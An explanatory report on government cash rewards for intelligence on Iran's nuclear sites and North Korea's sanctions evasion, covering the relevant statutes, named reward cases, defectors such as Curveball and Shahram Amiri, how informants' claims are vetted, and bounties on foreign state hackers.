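Five days later Iran went further, arguing in a statement to IAEA members that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan attacks. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported the statement, along with Iran's claim that the reward offer gave no firm assurance that anyone would protect inspection data. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany responded by citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle now kept inspectors from returning.

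Iran's worry about leaks has some basis in the American statute. The clause that excludes officials covers employees of American government bodies and of foreign governments, but it does not mention international organizations such as the IAEA. An inspector who sold his notes would break the agency's confidentiality rules, but the clause would not make him ineligible for a reward. The State Department could remove this part of the complaint by announcing that it will not pay anyone for information obtained through IAEA work. Tehran would still object to the offer as a whole, but the United States would lose little, because the agency already shares its main findings on Iran with member states.

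### What money can buy that satellites and inspectors cannot

Satellites cannot photograph the inside of a tunnel. Commercial images of Pickaxe Mountain show vehicles and construction work, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that imagery could not confirm any centrifuges inside, according to EconoTimes. A labourer who had poured concrete there could describe the size of the halls and the electrical supply, and an installer could say whether centrifuges had arrived.

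Inspectors can count machines and take samples only where the host state lets them in. In the quarter before the November board meeting, they visited one place in Iran, the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged and which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant is the case best suited to a reward. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it on the day the bombing started. They cancelled the visit, and Liechtenstein reported that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Any driver who had delivered equipment there could supply its location.

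The uranium is harder to track because it can be moved. The IAEA's last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which Grossi has said could yield up to 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, so it has missed about 17. A stock of that size would fit in a few vehicles. Satellites might spot a convoy by luck, but someone who loaded the cylinders would know where they went, which is presumably why the State Department asked about movements.

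A paid informant can also supply information about past activity that renewed inspections may never recover. Inspectors normally keep *continuity of knowledge* by counting an item once and then using seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved or altered it. When that monitoring lapses, they have to rebuild the record from the operator's own paperwork. Iran cut back the monitoring of its centrifuge workshops in 2021. Even if it opened every known building, inspectors could count the rotors there but could not easily tell how many more Iran had made and put elsewhere. A storekeeper's ledger could help them work that out. In November 2025 the IAEA's board asked for the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium and for its centrifuge inventories, as the IAEA (2026) noted the following June. An insider's records might contain information on all of these.

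A government could order work on a warhead without any change that a camera would detect, and inspectors who measure uranium would learn of it late, if at all. Only someone who attended the meeting or saw the order could report it early. Such people are few and closely watched, and in a country that executes people for spying, $20 million may not tempt them. Lower-ranking workers are easier to reach but know less about the government's intentions.

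In all these cases, the United States pays for claims, which are weaker evidence than measurements. A worker can say that cylinders went into a certain tunnel, but can't reliably say how much uranium they contained or at what purity. People may also invent claims for money and a new home, as some Iraqi defectors did before the 2003 invasion. If inspectors had access, they could test a tip about Isfahan in an afternoon. Without them, the United States has to compare the tip with intercepted messages, satellite images and other informants' accounts, and it may be tempted to bomb the site instead, which could bury the evidence. The agency last estimated Iran's uranium stock at the time of the June 2025 bombing, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check it since.

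## Offers aimed at North Korea's money and procurement

Since 2 August 2017, a clause that Congress wrote specifically for North Korea has let the Secretary of State pay for information that leads to "the disruption of financial mechanisms" of anyone who does certain kinds of business with or for the country. To pay for tips about Iran's nuclear sites, by contrast, the State Department has to stretch a law about terrorism. North Korea needs foreign currency to buy parts and materials abroad for its missiles and nuclear weapons. The rewards are meant to cut off that currency by exposing the people who earn, move and spend it.

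### What the 2017 clause covers

*The Korea Interdiction and Modernization of Sanctions Act* (2017), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of an earlier bill containing the idea, says the aim was to encourage whistleblowers to report violations of financial sanctions. The clause that became law is wider, taking its list of conduct from the 2016 North Korea sanctions law, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Designation of persons*. That section contains 15 grounds on which the President must sanction someone and 14 more on which he may.

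The compulsory grounds for sanctions include supplying goods for weapons of mass destruction, selling luxury goods to North Korea, laundering money for its government, hacking on its behalf and insuring its ships. The optional grounds include supplying crude oil, buying textiles, sending North Korean workers abroad to earn revenue for the state, and helping a North Korean bank run a branch. A tip qualifies if its target has done any of these things and the information leads to the disruption of the target's finances. The target can be of any nationality and need not already be under sanctions.

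The rewards law cites the list as section 2914 instead of section 9214. The error dates from the 2017 Act, U.S. Congress' *115th Congress Public Law 44*, which gives the correct number elsewhere. Congress did not fix it when it amended the same paragraph in 2021. The error should do no harm, since the Act also names the 2016 law and the two subsections it means.

A more important gap opened in 2019, when Congress added further compulsory grounds for sanctions in a new subsection but did not extend the rewards clause to it. One of the new grounds is selling North Korea a significant number of ships. To qualify for a reward, a clerk who reported a broker for selling old tankers to North Korea would therefore have to fit her tip under another ground, such as support for a company already under sanctions.

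The clause is easier to use than the law behind the Iran offer because it doesn't require an act of terrorism, an American victim or an arrest. The U.S. Code does not define "financial mechanisms", so the Secretary can decide whether a closed bank account or an impounded cargo is enough. But a missile engineer in Pyongyang who sent the United States a set of drawings would earn nothing under this clause without also showing who had paid for the parts.

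Rewards for Justice has set the maximum at $5 million, a fifth of what the statute generally allows. The offer initially covered ship-to-ship transfers of banned goods and North Koreans working abroad, as Hotham reported in *U.S. offering million-dollar rewards for intel on North Korean sanctions-busting*. In December 2020 the State Department opened a separate website for tips, dprkrewards.com, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Launches Website for Reporting North Korea Sanctions Violations*. The offer now also covers luxury goods, money laundering and cyber theft. The department has also used the hacking clause, which Congress passed the same day, against North Korean military hackers.

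### Kwek, the Silverstar firms and the tobacco traders

The State Department has repeatedly named specific targets in its North Korea offers. Some of these offers come from Rewards for Justice under the 2017 clause. Others come from the Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program and pay only if there is an arrest or conviction.

| Date | Program | Target | Maximum | What is publicly known since |
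|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Rewards for Justice | Kwek Kee Seng, Singapore shipowner | $5 million | No announced arrest |
| April 2023 | Organized crime program | Sim Hyon-sop, North Korean banker, and two Chinese nationals | $5 million for Sim, $500,000 for each of the others | None arrested as of June 2026 |
| May 2024 | Rewards for Justice | Three IT workers and their manager | $5 million | No announced arrest |
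| December 2024 | Rewards for Justice | Yanbian Silverstar, Volasys Silverstar and 14 people | $5 million | No announced arrest of the 14 |
| July 2025 | Organized crime program | Sim and six other North Koreans | $15 million in total | Sim's whereabouts unknown |

Kwek was already under a US arrest warrant, issued in April 2021, when the State Department offered money for information on him. A US court had also ordered the forfeiture of the tanker in the case in July 2021, so the reward produced neither the charges nor the seizure. Willemyns's *US Offers $5 Million For Info On North Korean Smuggling* reported that Kwek's deliveries included fuel, luxury goods and weapon-making materials, and that North Korea's payments passed through shell companies in Panama and Singapore. The department presumably still lacked information on the rest of the network, including the accounts.

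The December 2024 offer concerned two firms that placed North Korean programmers in remote jobs. Yanbian Silverstar operated from Yanji, in north-eastern China, and Volasys Silverstar from Vladivostok, in Russia. According to Rewards for Justice, from April 2017 to 2023 the firms' managers and some 130 IT workers used the identities of hundreds of Americans to get hired, and brought in at least $88 million. That is very roughly $100,000 a year per worker. Some of the workers also extorted their employers by threatening to publish sensitive files.

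On the day of the offer, officials in Missouri displayed a wanted poster of 14 North Koreans accused in the scheme (The Korea Times, 2024). The 14 were three executives, two senior managers, four mid-level managers and five ordinary IT workers. Investigators already knew who ran the firms, but an informant could still help by identifying the Chinese bank accounts that received the wages. Under the 2017 clause, the informant could earn the reward even if none of the 14 were arrested.

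The offers of 24 July 2025 had stricter terms. In *United States Disrupts North Korea Revenue Generation* (2025), the U.S. Department of State set the maximum at $7 million for Sim, $3 million apiece for Kim Se-un and Myong Chol-min, and $500,000 apiece for the remaining four men, two of whom went by "Jack" and "Elvis". All seven faced charges over the tobacco trade. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Myong, Kim and the front company Sobaeksu on the same day. According to its *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK's Weapons Programs*, Sobaeksu had sent IT workers to Vietnam and bought goods for the nuclear program.

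The two programs give informants different ways to make contact. For tips on the seven men, the State Department gave an FBI number that takes calls, texts and WhatsApp messages, though China blocks WhatsApp. Rewards for Justice uses a Tor address and has social media accounts in Korean and Mandarin. An accountant in Yanji would run less risk contacting Rewards for Justice, and could be paid without an arrest, which China is unlikely to make.

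### How a tip could have stopped the tobacco trade

In the tobacco case, the best documented of these, prosecutors charged Sim in 2022 along with three Chinese nationals, Jin Guanghua, Qin Guoming and Han Linlin. They alleged that from 2009 to 2019 the four bought leaf tobacco for North Korean state-owned firms, which use it to make counterfeit cigarettes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and DPRK Facilitator Extradited to the United States*, about $74 million in payments passed through American banks in at least 310 transactions, and North Korea's resulting revenue was nearly $700 million. Counterfeit cigarettes can bring in as much as $20 for every $1 they cost, so a fairly small purchase of leaf could produce that much revenue.

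Suppose a freight agent in the Chinese port of Dalian prepared one of the false bills of lading, the documents that record what a ship carries and for whom. He sends the Americans a copy and the name of the company that paid him. If officials verify the information, they can act in several ways.

The quickest route to a reward is to stop the money. A dollar payment between two foreign companies usually passes through a bank in the United States, and the Justice Department said that the banks would have frozen, blocked, investigated or declined these payments had they known of North Korea's involvement. A warning to one bank could halt the next transfer, and prosecutors could then ask a court to seize the money. That would plausibly count as disrupting a financial mechanism, so the agent could qualify for a reward even if no one went to prison.

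A sanction takes longer but reaches further, because when the Treasury sanctions a person, it also blocks any company in which blocked people own 50 percent or more. The Treasury needs an administrative finding rather than a trial. Willkie's *Chinese national pleads guilty for role in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, noted that Jin owned exactly 50 percent of the front companies, which were registered in New Zealand, Britain, China and the United Arab Emirates. A sanction on Jin alone would therefore have blocked all of them. A share register from an informant might have been more useful than shipping documents.

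Indictments are the hardest of these to turn into results because prosecutors have to find the defendant and then persuade a jury. Australian police arrested Jin on 23 March 2023 as he tried to leave for China, and Australia extradited him in September 2024. His lawyers, Burnham & Gorokhov (2026), said the court in Washington dismissed five money-laundering counts before trial because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. The first trial ended in October 2025 without a verdict. In April 2026 a second jury acquitted Jin of conspiracy to commit bank fraud and could not agree on the remaining charges.

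On 4 June 2026 Jin pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The judge sentenced him to 48 months, with credit for time served, and he agreed to be removed to China afterwards.

Nothing public suggests that a reward helped catch Jin. The State Department announced its offers for Sim, Qin and Han in late April 2023, a month after Jin's arrest, so it had no need to offer one for him. The Justice Department credited its own investigators and the Australian authorities and mentioned no informant. The State Department could have secretly paid someone under the standing offer, but a simpler explanation for the arrest is that Jin was living in a country that extradites to the United States, while his three co-defendants, as far as anyone knows, were not.

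The law allows the State Department to pay for information leading to an arrest or a conviction. If an informant had led police to Jin, the informant could have qualified for a reward when Jin was arrested in March 2023, even though the second jury deadlocked three years later.

### Two payments of $5 million

The State Department has paid $5 million each to two people who helped block an illegal North Korean financial scheme, according to The Asia Business Daily's report on the Kwek offer, *US Issues First International Wanted Notice for North Korea Sanctions Violator*. Both payments were the maximum under the standing offer, and both were for the kind of result that the 2017 clause describes. The program's other publicly known results mainly involve finding wanted men.

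Neither the recipients nor the scheme is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $10 million was well spent. For comparison, the Silverstar firms brought in about $13 million to $15 million a year. If the two tips closed down a network of that size, North Korea would have lost more than the rewards cost within a year, provided the workers did not move to another front company.

By December 2024 the State Department had added disrupting "illicit DPRK [North Korean] revenue flows" to its standard list of what rewards had achieved, but it gave no new examples. The program's published total has not changed since 2022, so it would not necessarily include a later payment for information on North Korea.

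North Korea's income has meanwhile remained large. In July 2025 the Treasury put the revenue from IT workers at hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it withheld from the workers' wages. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, 300 times the maximum reward. OFAC estimated that in 2018, around the time the offer began, North Korean ports received at least 263 tanker deliveries of fuel from banned ship-to-ship transfers. If the tankers were full, they carried 3.78 million barrels, more than seven times what the UN allowed for the year.

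These figures make it hard to believe that rewards have changed North Korea's overall finances, but they don't show that the offer failed, because nobody knows what the country would have earned without it. A successful tip closes one account or exposes one company, and registering another company is cheap.

Sometimes the Americans needed more than information to arrest a suspect. The United Arab Emirates revoked Sim's residency visa in 2019, but the pandemic delayed his departure by nearly three years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Wanted by the FBI for $7 million*. Emirati officials presumably knew where to find him for much of that time. He had apparently left by the time the State Department first offered money for him, in 2023. If he is now in North Korea or China, even his exact address would probably not lead to an arrest, and so would not earn an informant the $7 million.

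### Why brokers and crews are easier to reach than scientists

A North Korean warhead designer has almost no way to learn of an American reward. Ordinary North Koreans cannot use the global internet, very few are allowed to travel, and the state can punish a whole family for one person's disloyalty. Even if he managed to send a message, he would have to escape before he could spend the money.

A shipbroker in Singapore or a bank clerk in Dubai can read the offer on his phone, send a photograph of a document the same evening and receive payment in the country where he lives. He usually works with the North Koreans for money, so a larger sum may persuade him to inform on them. In many places he would also be reporting a crime under local law.

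There are also many such people, because North Korea cannot trade without them. C4ADS (2022), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied shipments of luxury goods to North Korea. It found that the companies involved operated in several countries and also took part in ship-to-ship transfers, coal exports, overseas labour and arms sales. A clerk who handles the paperwork for a shipment of limousines may therefore have seen evidence of a weapons deal too.

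The IT schemes need helpers in the United States. Some run "laptop farms", homes where they keep computers that employers have sent to supposed American staff but that North Koreans operate from abroad. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced sentences of 108 and 92 months for two Americans who had assisted such a scheme. It also reported that three others had pleaded guilty in Georgia after lending their identities to the workers. A neighbour, flatmate or personnel manager who became suspicious could have reported any of them.

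Many of the best-informed outsiders have committed crimes themselves. The rewards law does not exclude smugglers or money launderers, so one partner in a front company could inform on the other. But the law does not guarantee informants immunity, so a launderer who contacted the FBI would be giving it evidence of his own crimes in return for a reward that the Secretary could refuse to pay.

North Koreans posted abroad fall somewhere between these groups and the scientists. They can get online, they handle money, and they have occasionally been prosecuted in US courts. A judge in Washington sentenced the businessman Mun Chol Myong to 45 months for laundering funds through American banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean National Sentenced for Money Laundering Offenses*. The IT workers in Yanji kept little of what they earned, so they would have had a strong financial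 reason to send in the firm's account numbers. But they were living in China, which could send them home, and their families were probably still in North Korea.

Outsiders' knowledge is limited. A freight agent in Dalian might know who ordered a shipment of graphite, which bank paid for it and where the ship unloaded, but he is unlikely to know whether the graphite went into a missile.

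## Paying defectors from weapons programs

A missile engineer knows far more than a freight agent in Dalian, but he is unlikely to be able to report it and carry on with his life, as the agent might. A foreign state that wants everything he knows usually has to get him out of the country and look after him.

Paying for a tip is a single transaction, but a defector may depend on the host state for decades. The state has to find him a home, an income and sometimes a new name. Intelligence officers then question him for weeks or months, a process called *debriefing*, because he does not know which details matter and they do not know what to ask. He has usually left relatives behind, and his old government can imprison them or use them to draw him back.

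A defector's knowledge starts to go out of date when he leaves. Once his employers notice he has gone, they can move equipment and change plans. He will not hear about these changes, but a recruited agent still in his job would. According to *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton 2019), the CIA and FBI questioned a former Iraqi captain in October 2001 about a training camp he had last seen in May 1995.

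The host country has to commit to a defector before it knows what information he has. Orton describes a senior Iraqi diplomat in Europe who wanted to defect in July 2001. The CIA turned him down because it thought his academic background and short government career made him unlikely to know much.

### The pilot who had not heard of the reward

A machine is easier to buy than information, because experts can test it. In April 1953, near the end of the Korean War, the American commander, General Mark Clark, offered $100,000 (about $1.2 million today) to the first pilot who delivered an airworthy MiG-15, the best Soviet fighter of the time. The Air Force wanted to test the plane against its own F-86 Sabre, according to Kadena Air Base's *The MiG-15 and the Kadena Connection*. American aircraft dropped leaflets advertising the reward as part of the plan, called Operation Moolah.

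No pilot had defected by the armistice on 27 July. The North Korean MiG pilots flew from Manchuria, in China, and never saw the leaflets, according to *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026). On 21 September a 21-year-old North Korean lieutenant, No Kum-sok, landed a MiG-15 at Kimpo air base near Seoul.

Early newspaper reports credited the reward for No's defection. But the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force notes that he had not seen a leaflet and did not know about the money. He later said the reward would probably have made little difference to him, according to Military History Now's *Operation Moolah* (2015). A review of his biography in The Washington Times (2015) attributes his flight to disgust with Kim Il Sung's dictatorship. His mother had reached the South in 1951, so he also had someone to join there.

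The Air Force had not set aside money for the reward and had to find it after he landed. The United States paid him $100,000 for an aircraft it would have received anyway, though the offer may also have affected morale in the communist air forces.

The MiG's value did not depend on its pilot's honesty. The same was true in 1976, when the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 to Japan and received asylum in the United States. American and Japanese specialists took the plane apart and found that it was less formidable than Western governments had feared. A scientist who arrives with only his memory brings no equipment for specialists to examine.

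### What South Korea pays

South Korea has a published scale of rewards for defectors. In March 2017 its Ministry of Unification proposed raising the maximum for those who bring valuable intelligence to 1 billion won, then about $860,000. DW reported that this was four times the old limit and the first change in 20 years. The scale also covers military equipment, from aircraft and tanks to small arms, with payments based on its importance, according to the BBC's *South Korea boosts reward for defectors from North to $860,000*.

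VOA reported that the increase was meant to persuade more of the North Korean elite to leave. NPR's *Amid Kim Jong Nam Furor, South Korea Hikes Reward* (2017) cited a Yonhap news agency report in which a ministry official gave a different reason, that many North Koreans hesitate because they fear they will not be able to make a living in the South. They may also owe large sums to the smugglers who get them out. Part of the reward therefore works as a relocation grant.

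Payments have been much smaller than the maximum. In 2022 the ministry paid 398 million won (about $296,000) to 64 defectors, The Korea Times reported. The largest payment, 148 million won (about $110,000), was still below the old limit, and the smallest was 3 million won (about $2,200). Excluding the largest, payments averaged about 4 million won ($3,000). By July 2023 another 15 people had received a total of 163 million won.

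All defectors also receive housing and other support, whether or not they know anything useful, so a cook or farmer doesn't need to invent a visit to a missile factory in order to stay. He could still lie for extra money, but he would be risking his reputation for a few thousand dollars. More than 34,000 North Koreans had arrived by the end of 2023, according to the Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors*.

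### Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in 2009 during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia and turned up in the United States. He was believed to have been reporting to the CIA from inside Iran before he asked to leave, and was reported to have supplied information about a secret nuclear site, according to NPR's *Iran Executes Scientist, Bringing Deadly End To A 'Wilderness Of Mirrors'* (2016). American officials reportedly put the CIA's payment to him at about $5 million.

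In 2010 he said in one video that the CIA had kidnapped him, and in another that he had come voluntarily to study. He badly missed his son in Tehran, according to a New York Times report that Snopes (2016) quoted. He then walked into the Pakistani embassy in Washington, which looks after Iran's interests in the United States. PBS's *Nuclear scientist in Iran executed for treason* (2016) reports that he said American officials had abducted him and were putting him under psychological pressure.

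Amiri flew home in July 2010, reportedly without the money. Iran's government welcomed him as a hero and broadcast his reunion with his son. It then secretly detained and tried him, and the court convicted him of spying for the United States. The government did not admit the detention and trial until it had executed him in August 2016, according to AP's *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery* (2016).

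Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly what happened. The possibilities listed in *The Saga of Shahram Amiri* (HaghighatNejad, 2016), a long account for the news site IranWire, include that Saudi Arabia and the United States abducted him and that he was a double agent. He more likely defected and then changed his mind, since kidnappers would probably not have let him walk into an embassy and fly home. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) notes that it is still unclear whether he returned willingly or because someone had threatened his family.

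If he did defect for money, $5 million was enough to bring him to America but not to keep him there without his son. His return may also have helped Iran, because its interrogators could ask him what the Americans had wanted to know and infer what the Americans did not know. An engineer with children who is considering the November 2026 offer may care more about whether the United States would relocate the children too than about the size of the reward.

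### Curveball's reward was asylum

An informant can have a strong motive to lie even without a cash reward on offer. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Alwan al-Janabi, applied for asylum in Germany. Valuable intelligence could move an applicant to the front of the queue, according to The World's *Curveball's intelligence* (2013). Al-Janabi told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories.

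The Germans passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 under the code name Curveball. These reports were the main reason American intelligence agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating in October 2002 that it had them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, sets out the evidence. After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories.

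Curveball had worked at the government office he described, but it fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret program began. He also claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA formally withdrew his reports in May 2004.

The CIA suspected that the Iraqi defector known as Curveball had lied to gain permanent asylum. In December 2002 one of its officers had written that he was more cooperative "when he needed resettlement assistance" and less helpful afterwards. His reporting had declined once he had the German equivalent of a green card. In 2011 he gave a political motive, saying he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. He may have had both motives, and a ban on cash rewards would not have removed either.

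His claims may also have grown as they passed between governments. Five German intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that they had warned the Americans he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. Their account is hard to reconcile with the accident described in the American reports.

### The Iraqi National Congress program

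The United States also paid an organisation to find defectors. The Iraqi National Congress (INC) was a coalition of exiles, led by Ahmad Chalabi, that wanted to overthrow Saddam. The State Department gave the INC's foundation nearly $33 million between March 2000 and September 2003, according to *State Department* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The money paid for television broadcasts, a newspaper, offices and a program to collect information on Iraq.

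The State Department's inspector general questioned about $2.2 million of the first $4.3 million the department gave the Iraqi National Congress (INC). He found especially weak control over cash in the information program, but no evidence of fraud. The department doubted the value of the information and stopped funding its collection in 2002, and the Pentagon took over. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress*, a senior defence official recalled that the deputy national security adviser had not wanted to lose one of the few sources on Iraq when war was possible. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Cuts Funding to Iraqi Exiles in INC* (2004) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency then paid the INC about $335,000 a month until May 2004.

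The money was closer to a salary than a reward, because the INC received it every month whether or not a particular defector told the truth. The INC also had a political interest in stories that made war more likely. The defectors had their own reasons to cooperate. The captain who had seen the training camp went to work with the INC in March 2002 and left after what he called "hollow promises of meaningful employment".

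Some of the information was good. According to Orton, who is sympathetic to the INC, a 2006 Senate Intelligence Committee report found that the group's sources described Iraq's internal security services largely accurately and helped American forces find senior officials, including Saddam's sons.

Their information on weapons was worse. One defector described a new nuclear facility, and American intelligence used his account in its October 2002 estimate. Investigators later found no sign of nuclear work there, and the CIA and DIA concluded that he had never visited it, according to Kerr, in *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*. Another, an Iraqi major, seemed to confirm Curveball's account of mobile laboratories and passed a lie-detector test. In May 2002 the DIA warned other agencies that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report. Analysts were using the report again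 by July, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used it in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

Senators disagreed about the INC's influence. Rockefeller (2006), in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, told the Senate that the committee had found the INC trying to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors. Five Republican members responded that the INC's information had played little role in the judgments on Iraq's weapons, as *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief* reported. Both statements can be true. The WMD Commission called the effect of the INC's two fabricators on the overall assessments "negligible" and found no link between the INC and Curveball, the informant who did the most damage, who had come through the German asylum system.

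### How a good test can accept mostly false claims

Even careful officers can end up with mostly false informants if few of the people who come forward know anything. Suppose 1,000 people claim to have worked on a secret weapons program and 10 of them really did. A vetting test that accepts 90 percent of the genuine claimants and 5 percent of the false ones would let through 9 genuine claimants and about 50 false ones.

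The test accepts 9 of the 10 genuine claimants and about 50 of the 990 false ones (5 percent), so about 15 percent of the people it accepts are genuine. In general, the genuine share of those accepted is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of claimants who are genuine, *s* is the share of genuine claimants accepted and *f* is the share of false claimants accepted. Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495).

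The test is still useful because it raises the chance that a claimant who passes is genuine from 1 percent to 15 percent. That is high enough to justify taking satellite images of the place he describes, but not bombing it.

A larger reward changes who comes forward. The test is the same throughout the table except where a different one is listed, and all the numbers are invented.

| Illustrative case | Genuine claimants | False claimants | Genuine accepted | False accepted | Genuine share of accepted |
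|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 990 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Larger reward draws mostly fabricators | 12 | 3,000 | 10.8 | 150 | 7% |
| Larger reward draws insiders faster | 30 | 1,980 | 27 | 99 | 21% |
| Coaching lets 15% of false claimants pass | 10 | 990 | 9 | 148.5 | 6% |
| Starting case with a second check | 10 | 990 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 74% |
| Larger reward, mostly fabricators, with a second check | 12 | 3,000 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 54% |

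If the test stays the same, a larger reward improves the mix only if it increases the number of genuine claimants by a greater proportion than the number of false ones. For a weapons program, it seems likelier that false claimants would increase by the greater proportion, because more money does little to reduce the risks that keep real insiders silent, whereas anyone can invent a story. A larger reward also gives fabricators more reason to forge papers or rehearse, so more false claims may pass.

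A larger reward may still be worthwhile. In the table's second row, it brings in almost two more genuine insiders, one of whom might know where the uranium is. But the state then has to distinguish them from 100 more accepted fabricators, who take up officers' time and may mislead the government.

### Documents, samples and sites

The second check in the table accepts 80 percent of genuine claimants and 5 percent of false ones. It rejects about two of the nine genuine people who passed the first check, but it also rejects nearly all the remaining fabricators. It works only if it is *independent* of the first, meaning that the same trick does not beat both. A second polygraph, for example, would add little against a practised liar.

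Some fabricators are easy to expose in an interview. In February 2003 the DIA questioned a supposed Iraqi nuclear engineer who had come through the INC. According to Orton, he could not discuss advanced mathematics and described types of reactor that do not exist. He often went to the bathroom and came back remembering more, apparently after consulting his notes. The DIA ended contact and issued no reports from him.

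Curveball's lies were harder to detect because he was a chemical engineer and his designs were technically plausible. Analysts were also reassured that some buildings stood where he had said they did. A CIA officer pointed out that this showed only that Curveball had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work.

Documents are a better way to test a source's claims, but only if someone examines them. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. When the IAEA received copies, it quickly identified them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had gone months without properly examining the papers.

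Physical samples are harder to invent than testimony. In 1998 American tests of fragments from an Iraqi missile warhead found traces of VX, a nerve agent that Iraq denied having put into weapons. Samples show what somebody once made, but not whether production continues. They can also be inconclusive, as when an American official met Curveball in May 2000 to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, which might have supported his story about the accident.

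Checking a site that Curveball described could have exposed him before the war. He said that trailers carrying the laboratories drove in and out of a facility at Djerf al-Naddaf, but satellite images showed a six-foot wall across their route. Two foreign intelligence services noticed this in 2001. American analysts dismissed the discrepancy, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

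The travel records that finally convinced most analysts that the Iraqi defector known as Curveball had fabricated his account came from Iraq after the 2003 invasion, as did interviews with his former supervisors. A state that buys information on a closed program normally cannot visit a defector's old workplace to check his story. Sometimes a defection leads the defector's government to reveal more, as when Iraq gave UN inspectors a large cache of documents after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995.

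An honest defector can also be wrong. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy chemical weapons. An Iraqi scientist who left in the 1990s could have proved his identity, his job and everything he had seen, and still have told the Americans in good faith that weapons work was continuing.

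## Rewards that name foreign intelligence and military officers

A state that offers a reward for information on a named person already believes it knows what that person did. The United States has made such offers for Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers, most of whom live where American police cannot reach them. Since April 2025, Chinese police have offered rewards for alleged American operatives and Taiwanese officers.

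### What the hacking clause pays for

Most of the American offers are based on the 2017 hacking clause. Under this clause of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State may pay for the "identification or location" of anyone who, at a foreign government's direction or under its control, aids or abets a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The clause requires neither a capture nor criminal charges.

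The clause covers only computer crime, so it would not apply to a foreign officer who bribed an American engineer for blueprints unless he also helped somebody break into a computer. This is why nearly all the intelligence officers on American reward posters are hackers.

The State Department has varied how it uses the clause. HSToday's *Rewards for Justice Offers Up to $10M for Information on Foreign Interference* describes a reward for information on people who hack US elections, which the department offered before Congress wrote a separate election clause in 2021. Rewards for Justice's standing offer, announced in July 2021, covers only attacks on critical infrastructure. The department set that limit itself and has since gone beyond it. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department offered $10 million for information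 on Zhang Yu, a Chinese contractor whose alleged targets included a university and a law firm.

The table lists some of the main offers since 2022. Each was for up to $10 million, whatever the target's rank.

| Offer | Target | When prosecutors announced charges |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | 2020 |
| September 2022 | Three Iranians who worked for firms linked to the Revolutionary Guards | Same day |
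| April 2024 | Four Iranians, one of whom had worked for a Guards cyber unit | Same day (one man two months earlier) |
| September 2024 | Five officers of the GRU's Unit 29155 and a civilian | Same day (the civilian earlier) |
| September 2025 | Three officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service | 2022 |
| June 2026 | Unnamed members of two Russian hacking groups | The offer named nobody |
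| July 2026 | Government-linked associates of three Russians | Same day, for the three |
| August 2026 | Several of 17 Iranians who worked with the Mabna Institute | Same day (nine of the 17 in 2018) |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yu | July 2025 |

Offers for North Koreans more often use other clauses and pay less, as with the $7 million for the banker Sim Hyon-sop.

### What an offer can achieve without an arrest

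The United States does not appear to have arrested anyone after naming them in one of these offers. An offer might still keep an officer from travelling abroad, expose him, bring in new leads, deter others or publicly blame his government.

A wanted hacker risks arrest in any country that extradites to the United States, but the arrests so far came before the charges were public. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, Zhang's alleged partner, while he was on holiday in Milan on 3 July 2025, and the Justice Department unsealed the indictment afterwards. Italy sent him to Texas in April 2026. Fortune (2018) reported that Belgian police arrested Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in April 2018, and that the United States announced the case when he arrived there in October.

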